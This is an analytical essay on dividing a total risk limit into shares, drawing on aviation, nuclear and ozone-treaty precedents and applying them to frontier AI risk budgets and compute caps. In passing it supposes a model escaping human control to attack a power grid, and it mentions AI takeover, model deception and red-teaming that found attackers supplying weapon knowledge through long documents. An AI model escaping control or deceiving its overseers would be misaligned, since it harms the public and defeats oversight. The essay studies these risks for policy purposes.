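# When a Total Risk Limit Can Be Divided into Shares, and How Far Frontier AI Fits

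## How a total risk limit is divided into shares

A total risk limit is the most risk that a regulator or a society allows from all sources together over a stated period, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. No single company or machine part determines the total, so nobody can comply with the limit directly. Some industries therefore use top-down apportionment, which means setting the total first and then giving each source of risk a share that it must not exceed. The best-known example is in civil aviation, where a catastrophic fault in an airliner's systems should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. That figure comes from a division that British regulators made around the time of Concorde.

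Since 2025, researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI, general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Several companies build such models, and experts worry about harms ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks to human extinction. If society wants a single limit on the total risk of these harms, someone has to work out how much of it each developer may use.

Many safety rules set no limit on total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". These thresholds apply to each plant separately, so if the country builds twice as many plants, the permitted total risk roughly doubles. Apportionment instead starts from a fixed total, so a newcomer's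 share has to come out of someone else's or out of a reserve.

### The sum constraint

Call the total limit T. A hazard source is anything that the people doing the dividing count as a separate origin of the harm: a component failure, a plant, an AI model, a company. If there are n of them, with shares s₁ to sₙ, and source i actually poses a risk rᵢ, apportionment asks for two things:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ T

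rᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every source i

Whoever sets the shares makes sure the first line holds. The people responsible for each source can check the second without knowing what the others are doing, which is most of the method's appeal. For example, an engineer working on the landing gear does not need to see the autopilot's safety analysis.

The two lines keep the total within T only if the total risk is no bigger than the sum of the separate risks. Probability theory guarantees this for a list of possible accidents, because the chance that at least one happens never exceeds the sum of their individual chances, however they depend on one another. If the accidents are rare and independent, the sum is also very close to the exact chance. For a hundred independent accidents at one in a billion each, the sum is one in 10 million, and the exact chance is lower by about five parts in 100 million. The total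 can exceed T, however, if someone estimated rᵢ as if source i stood alone, when the real rᵢ depends on what the other sources do.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes giving the datasets, the hardware and the models in an AI system a maximum risk each and comparing the sum with an overall budget. It cautions that the sum can stay within the budget even when one component exceeds its share, because another has not used all of its own. It also cautions that if splitting the system into parts leaves some risk out, that missing risk must fit within the budget too. In the notation above, the first line becomes s₁ + … + sₙ + e ≤ T, where e is a reserve for the missing risk.

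The constraint does not determine how big each share should be. Equal shares satisfy it, and so do shares based on benefit, cost or bargaining power.

### Where one in a billion comes from

An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough, explains how regulators arrived at the number. The basic unit in the guidance is the failure condition, a defined state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures. Engineers class failure conditions by how severe their effects are. A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

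In the 1960s, while writing a safety standard for Concorde, the British Civil Aviation Authority took the probability of a severe accident to be on the order of one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. It therefore reasoned that all of Concorde's systems together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. The standard capped the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions but set no limit for any single one.

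That turned out to be hard to use. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, explains the difficulty: nobody can say whether a design meets a collective target until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft numerically and added up the results. The British regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. So in their general airworthiness requirements they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and they split the total equally:

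1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000,000 per flight hour, for all systems

1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982, and the values have not changed since Concorde. Less severe failure conditions have looser limits of about 1 in 10 million per flight hour for a "hazardous" one, which might seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about 1 in 100,000 for a "major" one.

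The accident rate came more or less from data, since people can count crashes and flight hours. The 10% is less certain, because it depends on how investigators assign causes. EASA credits the accident rate to "historical evidence", while the FAA says the British regulator "roughly" estimated the systems' part of it. *RA 1230*, the British military's rule on design safety targets, combines both steps into a single finding from past accidents.

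The regulators then decided that new designs should do no worse than past systems, which had caused about one severe accident in 10 million hours. EASA defends this only as "reasonable", which seems fair, but it was a policy choice that accident records could not have settled.

Regulators assumed that an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, a number EASA says they chose "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the total permitted risk while passing every individual check. *RA 1230* warns that a hundred may be too many for a simple drone and too few for a very complex aircraft, and it calls for the count to be validated. For certified drones of up to 5,670 kilograms, it gives a benchmark of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per failure condition. The looser figure, 1 in a million, assumes no more than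 ten catastrophic conditions.

Not everyone adds the shares back up afterwards. *RA 1230* describes setting design budgets as a "one-way process". For a military aircraft derived from a certified civil design, it does not require anyone to work back through the whole design and prove how much each failure condition contributes to the total. The case for the figure of a hundred therefore rests mostly on past experience. The FAA keeps the old values because airliners' safety record in service remains acceptable. That record is good evidence for the aviation rules as a whole but only weak evidence for the number itself, since other rules contributed much of the safety.

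Engineers further divide the one-in-a-billion limit for a failure condition among the individual failures that together cause it. Suppose a catastrophe needs two failures, one of which can go unnoticed for many flights. If the chance that the hidden failure is present is 1 in 1,000, the FAA's guidance lets the other occur about once in a million flight hours, because the two probabilities multiply to one in a billion. This is how ordinary parts can meet such a strict limit. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and the guidance counts any failures that might share a cause as one.

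European air traffic control provides another precedent. EUROCONTROL's *TLS Apportionment Method* (2003), a draft from the continent's air navigation organisation, starts from a "target level of safety", which allows air traffic management to contribute directly to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. Organisations then needed a way to divide this limit within and between their systems. The draft's method works downward from the service as a whole, through the functions that keep aircraft apart, to requirements on equipment, people and procedures.

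The draft also points out that air traffic control reduces the danger of collision but doesn't eliminate it, even when the system works perfectly. Failures can add only the difference between that remaining danger and the target. If, to invent a figure, perfect operation still left one accident per 100 million hours, the failures of all the equipment and staff would have to share the other 0.55 that the target allows. If perfect operation left two, the target could not be met however reliable the equipment and staff were.

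### What the aviation number leaves out

The FAA's figures apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The distinction matters because risks add up across failure conditions. If the whole fleet of one type of aircraft flies 50 million hours, a catastrophic failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per hour has about a 5% chance of ever occurring. If there really were a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of such events would be five.

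A computed probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure condition can happen. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it will accept a result within a factor of three of the limit.

No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, even if the design meets the numerical limits. A manufacturer cannot justify a valve whose failure would bring down the aeroplane by arguing that it fails only once in a trillion hours. The designer has to assume that the valve fails and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not occur, and it forbids using probabilities to make that judgement.

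The total leaves out some dangers. The FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on pilots' errors, and its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. Evacuation equipment is exempt from the numerical targets, and software is assigned a grade of development rigour instead of a failure rate. The one-in-a-billion share therefore applies to the part of aviation safety that can be treated statistically, and other kinds of rule cover the rest.

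### Six conditions

The British regulators could divide their total because six conditions held, some of them well and some of them only by assumption.

1. Listable sources: someone can write down everything that needs a share before handing the shares out. Aircraft engineers go through each function of the aeroplane and ask what would happen if it failed; the assumed hundred stood in for the length of that list.
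2. A common unit: the total and all the shares are amounts of the same thing. Aviation used the probability of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour, which let a fault in the hydraulics and a fault in the autopilot draw on one account.
3. Measurable rates: evidence can show whether a source is within its share. Service records and tests gave failure rates for components, and engineers combined these into an estimate for each failure condition.
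4. A controlling authority: some body can set the total, assign the shares, check their use and stop whoever exceeds one. Aviation regulators did all four, and a design that failed their checks got no certificate.
5. Shares that add up: if every source keeps to its share, the total stays within the limit. Catastrophic failure conditions are rare, and designers work to keep systems from disturbing one another, so a simple sum was close enough.
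6. A system that holds still long enough: the shares remain valid until someone next revises them. A certificate applies to a fixed design, and a manufacturer that modifies the design must reassess its safety analysis, even if only to confirm that the old one still applies.

Aviation did not meet all six perfectly. Regulators guessed the length of the list, and the rates were imprecise. The common unit was also imperfect, because a limit per flight hour caps the risk of an hour's flying in one aircraft, so the expected number of crashes in a year still grows with traffic. The division worked despite these weaknesses, partly because the ban on catastrophic single failures did not depend on any of the numbers.

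### The proposal to budget AI risk

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sixteen AI developers signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published safety frameworks, which are policies that link capabilities to safeguards. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. A developer might decide that once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, it must protect the model better against theft or pause its release.

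Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk, whereas aviation's criteria combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. The same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to it and how well defended their targets are, so a capability threshold is not a share of a total risk limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds are largely qualitative and too loosely worded to enforce consistently.

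AI developers usually set capability thresholds without stating a total risk limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the frameworks against a checklist, scored one developer 9% on setting a risk tolerance. The graders found only a "proto risk tolerance" in its capability thresholds and asked the company to state the maximum risk it would accept in each domain. There is no agreed figure the company could adopt. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls the lack of common criteria for intolerable risk a persistent challenge.

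Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, tried to supply the missing total. They ask each developer to start by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed, preferably in the form "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". The developer may then treat the tolerance as a "budget" and divide it among different capabilities. A developer that wants to focus on coding, which also helps attackers, might allot more of the budget to cyber misuse and less to other dangers. Experts would guide the split, considering the benefits of each capability and the company's strategy. Concorde's regulators, by contrast, had divided their total equally because they had no better information.

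Each part of the budget then becomes a pair of measurable thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches the first, the developer must meet the second. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires a certain grade of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Fixing any two of risk tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. Developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they have to adjust capability. If the safeguards fall short, development has to stop until they improve.

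The weak step is connecting a test score to a probability of real-world harm. According to the paper, this "remains challenging", and current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance.

Campos and colleagues illustrate a further problem when they mistake a share of the aviation limit for the total. They write that the FAA limits catastrophic accidents to fewer than one per billion flight hours, which they convert into one event per 114,155 years of continuous flight. But that limit applies to each failure condition. Regulators derived it from a total for all of an aircraft's systems, which is a hundred times looser, or about one event per 1,140 years of flight. Even that total leaves out the nine tenths of accidents that the British regulator attributed to other causes.

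A company's risk budget limits the total risk from all companies only if it is a share of a larger budget. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. They would like regulators to set it through a democratic process, but until that happens, each developer would set its own. If seven developers each adopt a tolerance of 1% a year, all seven can stay within budget while the risks add up to as much as 7%, and an eighth developer would raise the sum again. The proposal has no step for dividing a total among companies. Ziosi and colleagues see a related danger in judging a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Because the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can climb across the industry without anyone noticing.

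A risk budget for AI is easy to draw up on paper, but whether it would limit anything depends on the six conditions. The open questions are which of them fail for frontier AI, and whether the failure of any one rules out every form of apportionment. Aviation gives a reason not to assume that it does, since regulators there divided the total without a real list of sources.

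## Can the sources of catastrophic AI risk be listed?

The first of the six conditions is a list of everything that needs a share. People make these lists for frontier AI in three ways. Some list developers and their models. Others list pathways, the chains of events by which a model could lead to harm, such as a chatbot coaching an amateur through making a pathogen. Others list final outcomes, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid.

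Ideally, a list would be complete and its entries would not overlap. Overlap is the less serious fault. Any risk that two entries both cover counts against both shares, so the sum is too high and the limit is stricter than intended. If an entry is missing, the sum is too low, and total risk can exceed the limit even if everyone complies.

### Developers, pathways and outcomes

Developers are the easiest to count. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the gravest risks. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published safety frameworks.

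The number of models is growing faster than the number of companies. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon pass that mark. A regulator could still keep a register of them. Overlap is harder to avoid because companies adapt one another's models. Ziosi and colleagues note that this makes it less clear who is a model's producer and who is its user, so two companies may both answer for the same risk, or each may leave it to the other.

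Pathways are much harder to list. The twelve frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but their lists differ. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Cohere's includes malware, but also discriminatory outputs, which few people would call catastrophic.

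The entries also affect one another and overlap. Automated AI research does not kill anyone by itself, but it could make every other pathway more dangerous. If a model escapes human control and attacks a power grid, the damage could count against either the share for loss of control or the share for cyberattacks.

A list of outcomes can be complete by definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says Britain's National Risk Register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A regulator could sort all events that meet this definition into bands by death toll, with no gaps or overlap. But the bands would contain no information about causes, so a developer could not tell from them what to change.

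### How engineers close a list

Aircraft designers get their list from a functional hazard assessment. They start with the functions the aircraft is supposed to perform, such as slowing down on the runway. For each function, they ask what would happen if it failed completely, worked only partly, or came on at the wrong moment. They repeat these questions for each phase of flight, and they separate failures the crew would know about from those it would not. Losing the brakes, for example, is less dangerous if the pilots learn of it in the air and can choose a longer runway. Each distinct answer is listed as a failure condition.

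The list can be completed because the designers chose the functions. The brakes may fail in thousands of ways, but the engineers can write down "loss of braking on landing, without warning" without thinking of them all. They have to look for causes later, when they estimate the probability, but the entry that receives the share is already on the list.

The chemical industry's hazard and operability study works similarly. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to a process's parameters, looking for departures from what the designers intended. For example, they apply "no" to the flow of coolant and ask what would happen if the flow stopped.

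The sources of catastrophic risk are difficult to list for a general-purpose model. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use. Nobody can list the functions of a system that people use for whatever they like. Misuse is a further problem because it need not involve a malfunction. A model that explains how to make a virus more transmissible may be working as well as when it helps a vaccine researcher. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a failure to refuse is a departure from the design. But someone first had to decide which requests were dangerous, and that requires a list of pathways to harm.

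### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers could not agree that their list of possible accidents was complete, even though they know exactly what a reactor is for. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a pioneering study of the total risk from nuclear power stations, which became the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (usually called WASH-1400, its report number). Its analysts drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. They combined these with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its parts. From an enormous number of possible accident sequences, they kept the fairly small number they thought mattered.

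By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation. It announced that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of fatal injury in a reactor accident. Critics objected, a congressman wrote to express misgivings, and the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called a mathematically complete list "conceptually impossible". They argued that analysts instead need to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. They treated an omission as significant if including it would at least double the overall risk.

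The reviewers could not agree whether WASH-1400 passed that test. In its favour, nobody since 1975 had found a new accident sequence that would double the estimate. American reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for warning signs of unlisted accidents to start appearing. The reviewers knew of only one possible example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

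One member, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could be highly confident that the combined probability of known and unknown sequences was much lower than operating experience had already established. This seems to me the central point, though the group as a whole did not adopt it.

The study's estimated rate of core melts was up to a hundred times lower than the lowest rate that experience could rule out, so an omitted cause could have made the true risk ten times the estimate without being noticed.

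The reviewers also doubted WASH-1400's conclusion that some known causes (fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people) added almost nothing to the risk. They thought the study's margins of error were far too narrow. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed about the margins but argued that the central estimate was probably too high by a factor of about 12.

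In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the agency withdrew confidence in the study's figure for overall risk but supported wider use of its methods. NRC staff could still use those methods to compare accident sequences or alternative designs. This distinction matters for apportionment because analysts can rank the items on an incomplete list but cannot add them up to get the total risk.

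Ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had already listed this kind of accident. It had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving both too little attention.

The NRC now uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty that arises when an analysis leaves out contributors to risk. Some omissions are known, such as when a plant has no earthquake analysis or analysts have no agreed way to model the effects of ageing. The NRC accepts a bounding analysis for these, meaning a deliberately pessimistic calculation showing that the missing item is too small to matter. Analysts can't do this for omissions they are unaware of, so the NRC relies on other protections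 for those, such as safety margins.

### How AI developers make their lists

Companies that sign the EU code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others by listing candidates from five broad types of risk, ranging from public health to "society as a whole", and deciding which ones their model poses. The European Commission describes the types as "in some cases overlapping" and the code's catalogue of risk sources as "non-exhaustive". Signatories must also use open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

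The code requires companies to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, but it sets no number for the acceptable level of risk or the margin. It gives examples of what the margin should allow for, such as tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that attackers get around, but these examples do not include a risk missing from the list.

Researchers at MIT have instead tried to collect every risk. Their AI Risk Repository held just over 700 when MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* described it. By December 2025 it held more than 1,600, drawn from 65 published frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) gives 1,725 from 74 frameworks.

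The researchers extract entries from other people's lists, and different frameworks often describe the same danger, so the growth does not show that people are discovering hundreds of new dangers. There are still seven domains, and the number of subdomains has risen only from 23 to 24. This stability is mildly reassuring about the categories, but it does not help in dividing a limit, because a domain such as "malicious actors" is too broad to identify the pathways it contains. At the other extreme, splitting a 1% limit equally among 1,725 overlapping entries would give each about 0.0006%, which nobody could check.

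Red-teaming can find risks that the published lists lack. Testers play attackers or otherwise try to make a model misbehave, and in open-ended red-teaming they do not limit themselves to known categories. Campos and colleagues want both the developer's own team and outside teams to do this. In their example, once models could take in very long documents, a user could supply the biology relevant to a weapon. Earlier analysis might miss this by assuming that a model could help only if it had learned that biology in training.

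A find like that improves the list, but it also proves that the previous version was incomplete. If several independent teams kept finding the same things, that would be some evidence that little remained for red teams to find. But red teams test a model for days or weeks, and they can't reproduce everything that millions of users will connect it to.

Ziosi and colleagues find gaps at most stages of this work. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Safety frameworks focus more on what models can do than on how companies deploy them. Incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attract publicity over those that are most likely or most severe. Developers could fix some of this with more effort, but Ziosi and colleagues say that established risk management methods do not yet solve the problem of handling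 unknown risks and complex interactions. They also repeat a warning that a taxonomy can seem more complete than it is.

The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers' frameworks deliberately cover only a few risks: severe ones with a credible pathway to harm, where AI adds to the danger and the damage could be sudden or irreversible. Such a list is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for first, but using it to divide a total risk limit would be a mistake.

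### What one missing pathway does

Suppose a regulator sets a total risk limit of 1% a year and lists ten pathways, each with a share of 0.1%. Every pathway uses exactly its share. An eleventh pathway, which nobody has listed, carries a risk of 0.5% a year:

10 × 0.1% + 0.5% = 1.5%

The total risk is up to 1.5%, which is 1.5 times the limit, yet an inspector who checked every share would find nothing wrong. The regulator could have held back a reserve of 0.5% and given each listed pathway 0.05%, but it had no way to know how large the reserve should be, because it didn't know the size of the risk from the missing pathway. If that risk were 1% or more, no reserve would be enough.

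Deliberate misuse makes this worse, and the Forum points out that frontier AI frameworks deal with it more than aviation's rules do. Unlike a faulty hydraulic pump, a terrorist who finds the listed pathways blocked has a reason to look for an unlisted one. Better control of the listed pathways could therefore increase the risk from the others.

One could object that aviation's estimate of a hundred failure conditions was also a guess, and flying still became very safe, so AI shouldn't be held to a higher standard.

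The objection does show that a list can be useful without being perfect. But regulators guessed only the number of entries. Engineers still had to examine each new aircraft's functions and write the actual list. Service experience could then reveal a bad guess. Over a fleet's 50 million flight hours, three hundred catastrophic conditions, each at its limit, would produce about fifteen catastrophic failures, compared with five for a hundred conditions. Investigators would notice the difference, find the causes and add them to the next assessment.

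In the AI example, a risk of 1% a year means one catastrophe per century on average, while 1.5% means one every 67 years. Detecting the error from experience would take far too long, and the first data point might be the disaster the limit was meant to prevent. Smaller incidents and near misses could help, as Lewis and colleagues hoped they would for reactors. They are likely to be more informative about cyberattacks, which happen constantly, than about loss of control.

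### Listing something else instead

If pathways cannot be listed completely, a regulator might assign the shares to something that can be listed completely, such as outcomes. Aviation's failure conditions are closer to outcomes than to causes. A regulator could imitate them by listing functions that society depends on, such as electricity, clean water and payments, and asking how AI might disrupt each.

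Meta's framework already starts from outcomes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that one of them is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta then lists scenarios that could produce each outcome and asks whether its model would uniquely enable any of them. These scenarios are pathways, so the list of them can still be incomplete. It is also unclear who would be responsible for keeping to an outcome's share of the total limit. If the limit for power-grid failures is 0.1% a year, no single developer can ensure that it is met, and many of the failures would have nothing to do with AI.

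Another candidate is the bottleneck, a step that many pathways must pass through. Google DeepMind defines its capability thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause severe harm along the "main foreseeable paths". Protecting a bottleneck can block even pathways that nobody has thought of, if they pass through it. For instance, safeguards against model theft work regardless of what the thief plans to do with the model.

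But analysts identify bottlenecks by studying the pathways they can foresee, and an unforeseen pathway may bypass them. For example, dangerous knowledge was assumed to come only from training, but once models could read long documents, attackers could supply it that way, even if the developer had carefully removed it from the training data. Bottlenecks are also hard to include in a sum of risks, because the failure of one can open several pathways at once, and its share would have to cover all of them.

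The remaining option is to divide the limit among developers. If a 1% limit were split equally, each of five companies would get 0.2%, or each of fifteen about 0.07%. A company's share would cover every pathway that its models open, listed or not, so the missing 0.5% in the example would at least count against some company's share. Some harms would still count against no one's share, including those from models that outsiders have modified or stolen, unless the rules assigned them to the original developer.

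The larger drawback is that the shares would be hard to check. To find out whether a company is within its 0.2%, an assessor has to estimate the risk from its models, which again means adding up the risks from the pathways that people have thought of. Giving each developer a share settles who must answer for an unlisted pathway, but it does not help anyone find it. It does make the company that knows the model best responsible for looking, much as aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to write the hazard assessment for its own aircraft.

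## What would be shared out: choosing the unit

A regulator that treats developers as its hazard sources must also choose a unit of account, the quantity it uses to express the total and each developer's share, and to record how much each has used. Aviation's unit was a probability per flight hour. Proposals from late 2026 for slowing AI development instead use quantities that companies already track, such as computing power or a model's skill at predicting text.

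A unit suits this job if it passes five tests:

1. It can be summed. If one source uses 3 units and another uses 4, together they use 7.
2. Outsiders can measure it, so nobody has to take a company's word.
3. It is comparable across parties: one unit means the same at every company.
4. It is tied to the harm, so that using more of it means more danger.
5. It is hard to game. A company can't easily lower its recorded use while leaving the danger as it was.

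### The ozone treaty's weighted tonne

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Plain tonnes would have been a poor unit, because a tonne of one chemical does more damage than a tonne of another. Under Article 3, each country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depletion potential, the estimated ozone loss per tonne compared with a tonne of CFC-11. It then adds up the results. For a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8), the sum is:

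100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140

The treaty limits this sum and lets the country choose the mix. If electronics factories need more CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent, the country can make 10 tonnes more of it and 8 tonnes less CFC-11. The sum is still 140, and by the treaty's estimate the ozone layer is no worse off. Each country can therefore make the cheapest cuts first.

A country can swap one chemical for another only within the same group. Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, have weights from 3 to 10 and a separate limit, so a country cannot make up for extra halons by cutting CFCs.

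The weighted tonne does well on most of the tests. These chemicals last long enough to spread around the globe, so tonnes from different countries can be added together, and the weights are the same for everyone. Measurement is weaker because governments report their own figures, though scientists can compare the global total with air samples. The weights are also estimates, and the treaty provides for revising them. Trade restrictions helped to enforce the limits, but the limits could not have been enforced without an agreed unit.

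No candidate for AI does as well:

| Unit | Can be summed | Outsiders can measure it | Comparable | Tied to the harm | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-weighted tonne | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Probability of catastrophe per year | Nearly | No | In principle | Yes | No |
| Expected deaths per year | Yes | No | In principle | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Yes | With access to records | Yes | Weakly | Partly |
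| Percentage of compute spent on capabilities research | No | With access to records | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Capability index | No | Yes, for released models | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Log-perplexity | No | With access to the base model | After adjustment | Weakly | Partly |

### Probabilities and expected deaths

The probability of catastrophe per year is the unit closest to aviation's. When the probabilities from different sources are small, their sum is close to the total probability, and the unit is already defined in terms of harm. But it treats all catastrophes alike. If the definition starts at 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills 1,001 people counts the same as human extinction.

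Expected deaths, calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding the results, fix that. They can also be summed exactly, even when the events depend on one another. But the most extreme outcomes dominate the total. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people comes to 10 expected deaths, and so does a one-in-800-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. If an analyst raises the second probability to one in a million, the second figure rises from 10 to 8,000. A company's score would then depend almost entirely on a guess about the probability of extinction.

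Both units fail the second test because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The lack of a record also makes them easy to game, since a company that wants a lower figure can choose more optimistic assumptions and an inspector would struggle to prove them wrong.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Operations can be summed exactly, and an operation is the same at every company. Companies also need to track their chips for business reasons, so an auditor has records to inspect.

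Lawmakers have already used this unit, but only to trigger duties. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. None of these rules limits total computation across companies, so a hundred companies could each train a model just above the threshold if they met the resulting duties.

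The link between compute and danger is also weakening. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably fewer. A reply there notes that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Still, a model at or below 10²⁶ operations falls outside California's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is.

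As companies find more efficient ways to train models, the same number of operations produces more capable ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who makes this point and thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from efficiency. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow more capable models every year.

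### Capping the compute spent on capabilities research

One response is to limit the research that produces those efficiency gains. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log each job in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), then convert the hours on different chips into a single unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion ratio works roughly like the ozone treaty's weights, but it adjusts for a chip's speed rather than for harm.

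Next, the company would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. In an invented example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, and the rest goes to smaller uses or sits idle. The company would publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research.

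The second part of the proposal is a cap, which a blog version by Larsen and Dean (2026) sets at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

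The cap is a percentage of each company's chips, so it does not divide a fixed total. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, and one with 4 million could use 600,000. If both doubled their number of chips, their allowances would double too. A regulator could instead fix a total number of H100-hours for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, but someone would then have to decide how much each company gets.

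Auditors could measure this unit more accurately than a probability, though not perfectly. Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a reported share of 15% could be as high as 21%.

Companies also have reasons to keep the evidence private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had a high level of access to the company. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An auditor in that position can check whether a company is within its share, but rivals have to trust the auditor.

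Anthropic has nonetheless moved some way towards disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute, as one of three measures of its progress. It also describes the company's plan to embed outside evaluators who will monitor such figures.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that this category is hard to define precisely, and much research improves both capability and safety. For instance, a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning could help overseers catch deception and help the company train a better reasoner.

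Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it lists should substantially slow AI progress. This should remain true if companies adjust or relabel their work. Experts should largely agree on whether the definition covers an activity, even if they disagree about how useful that activity is.

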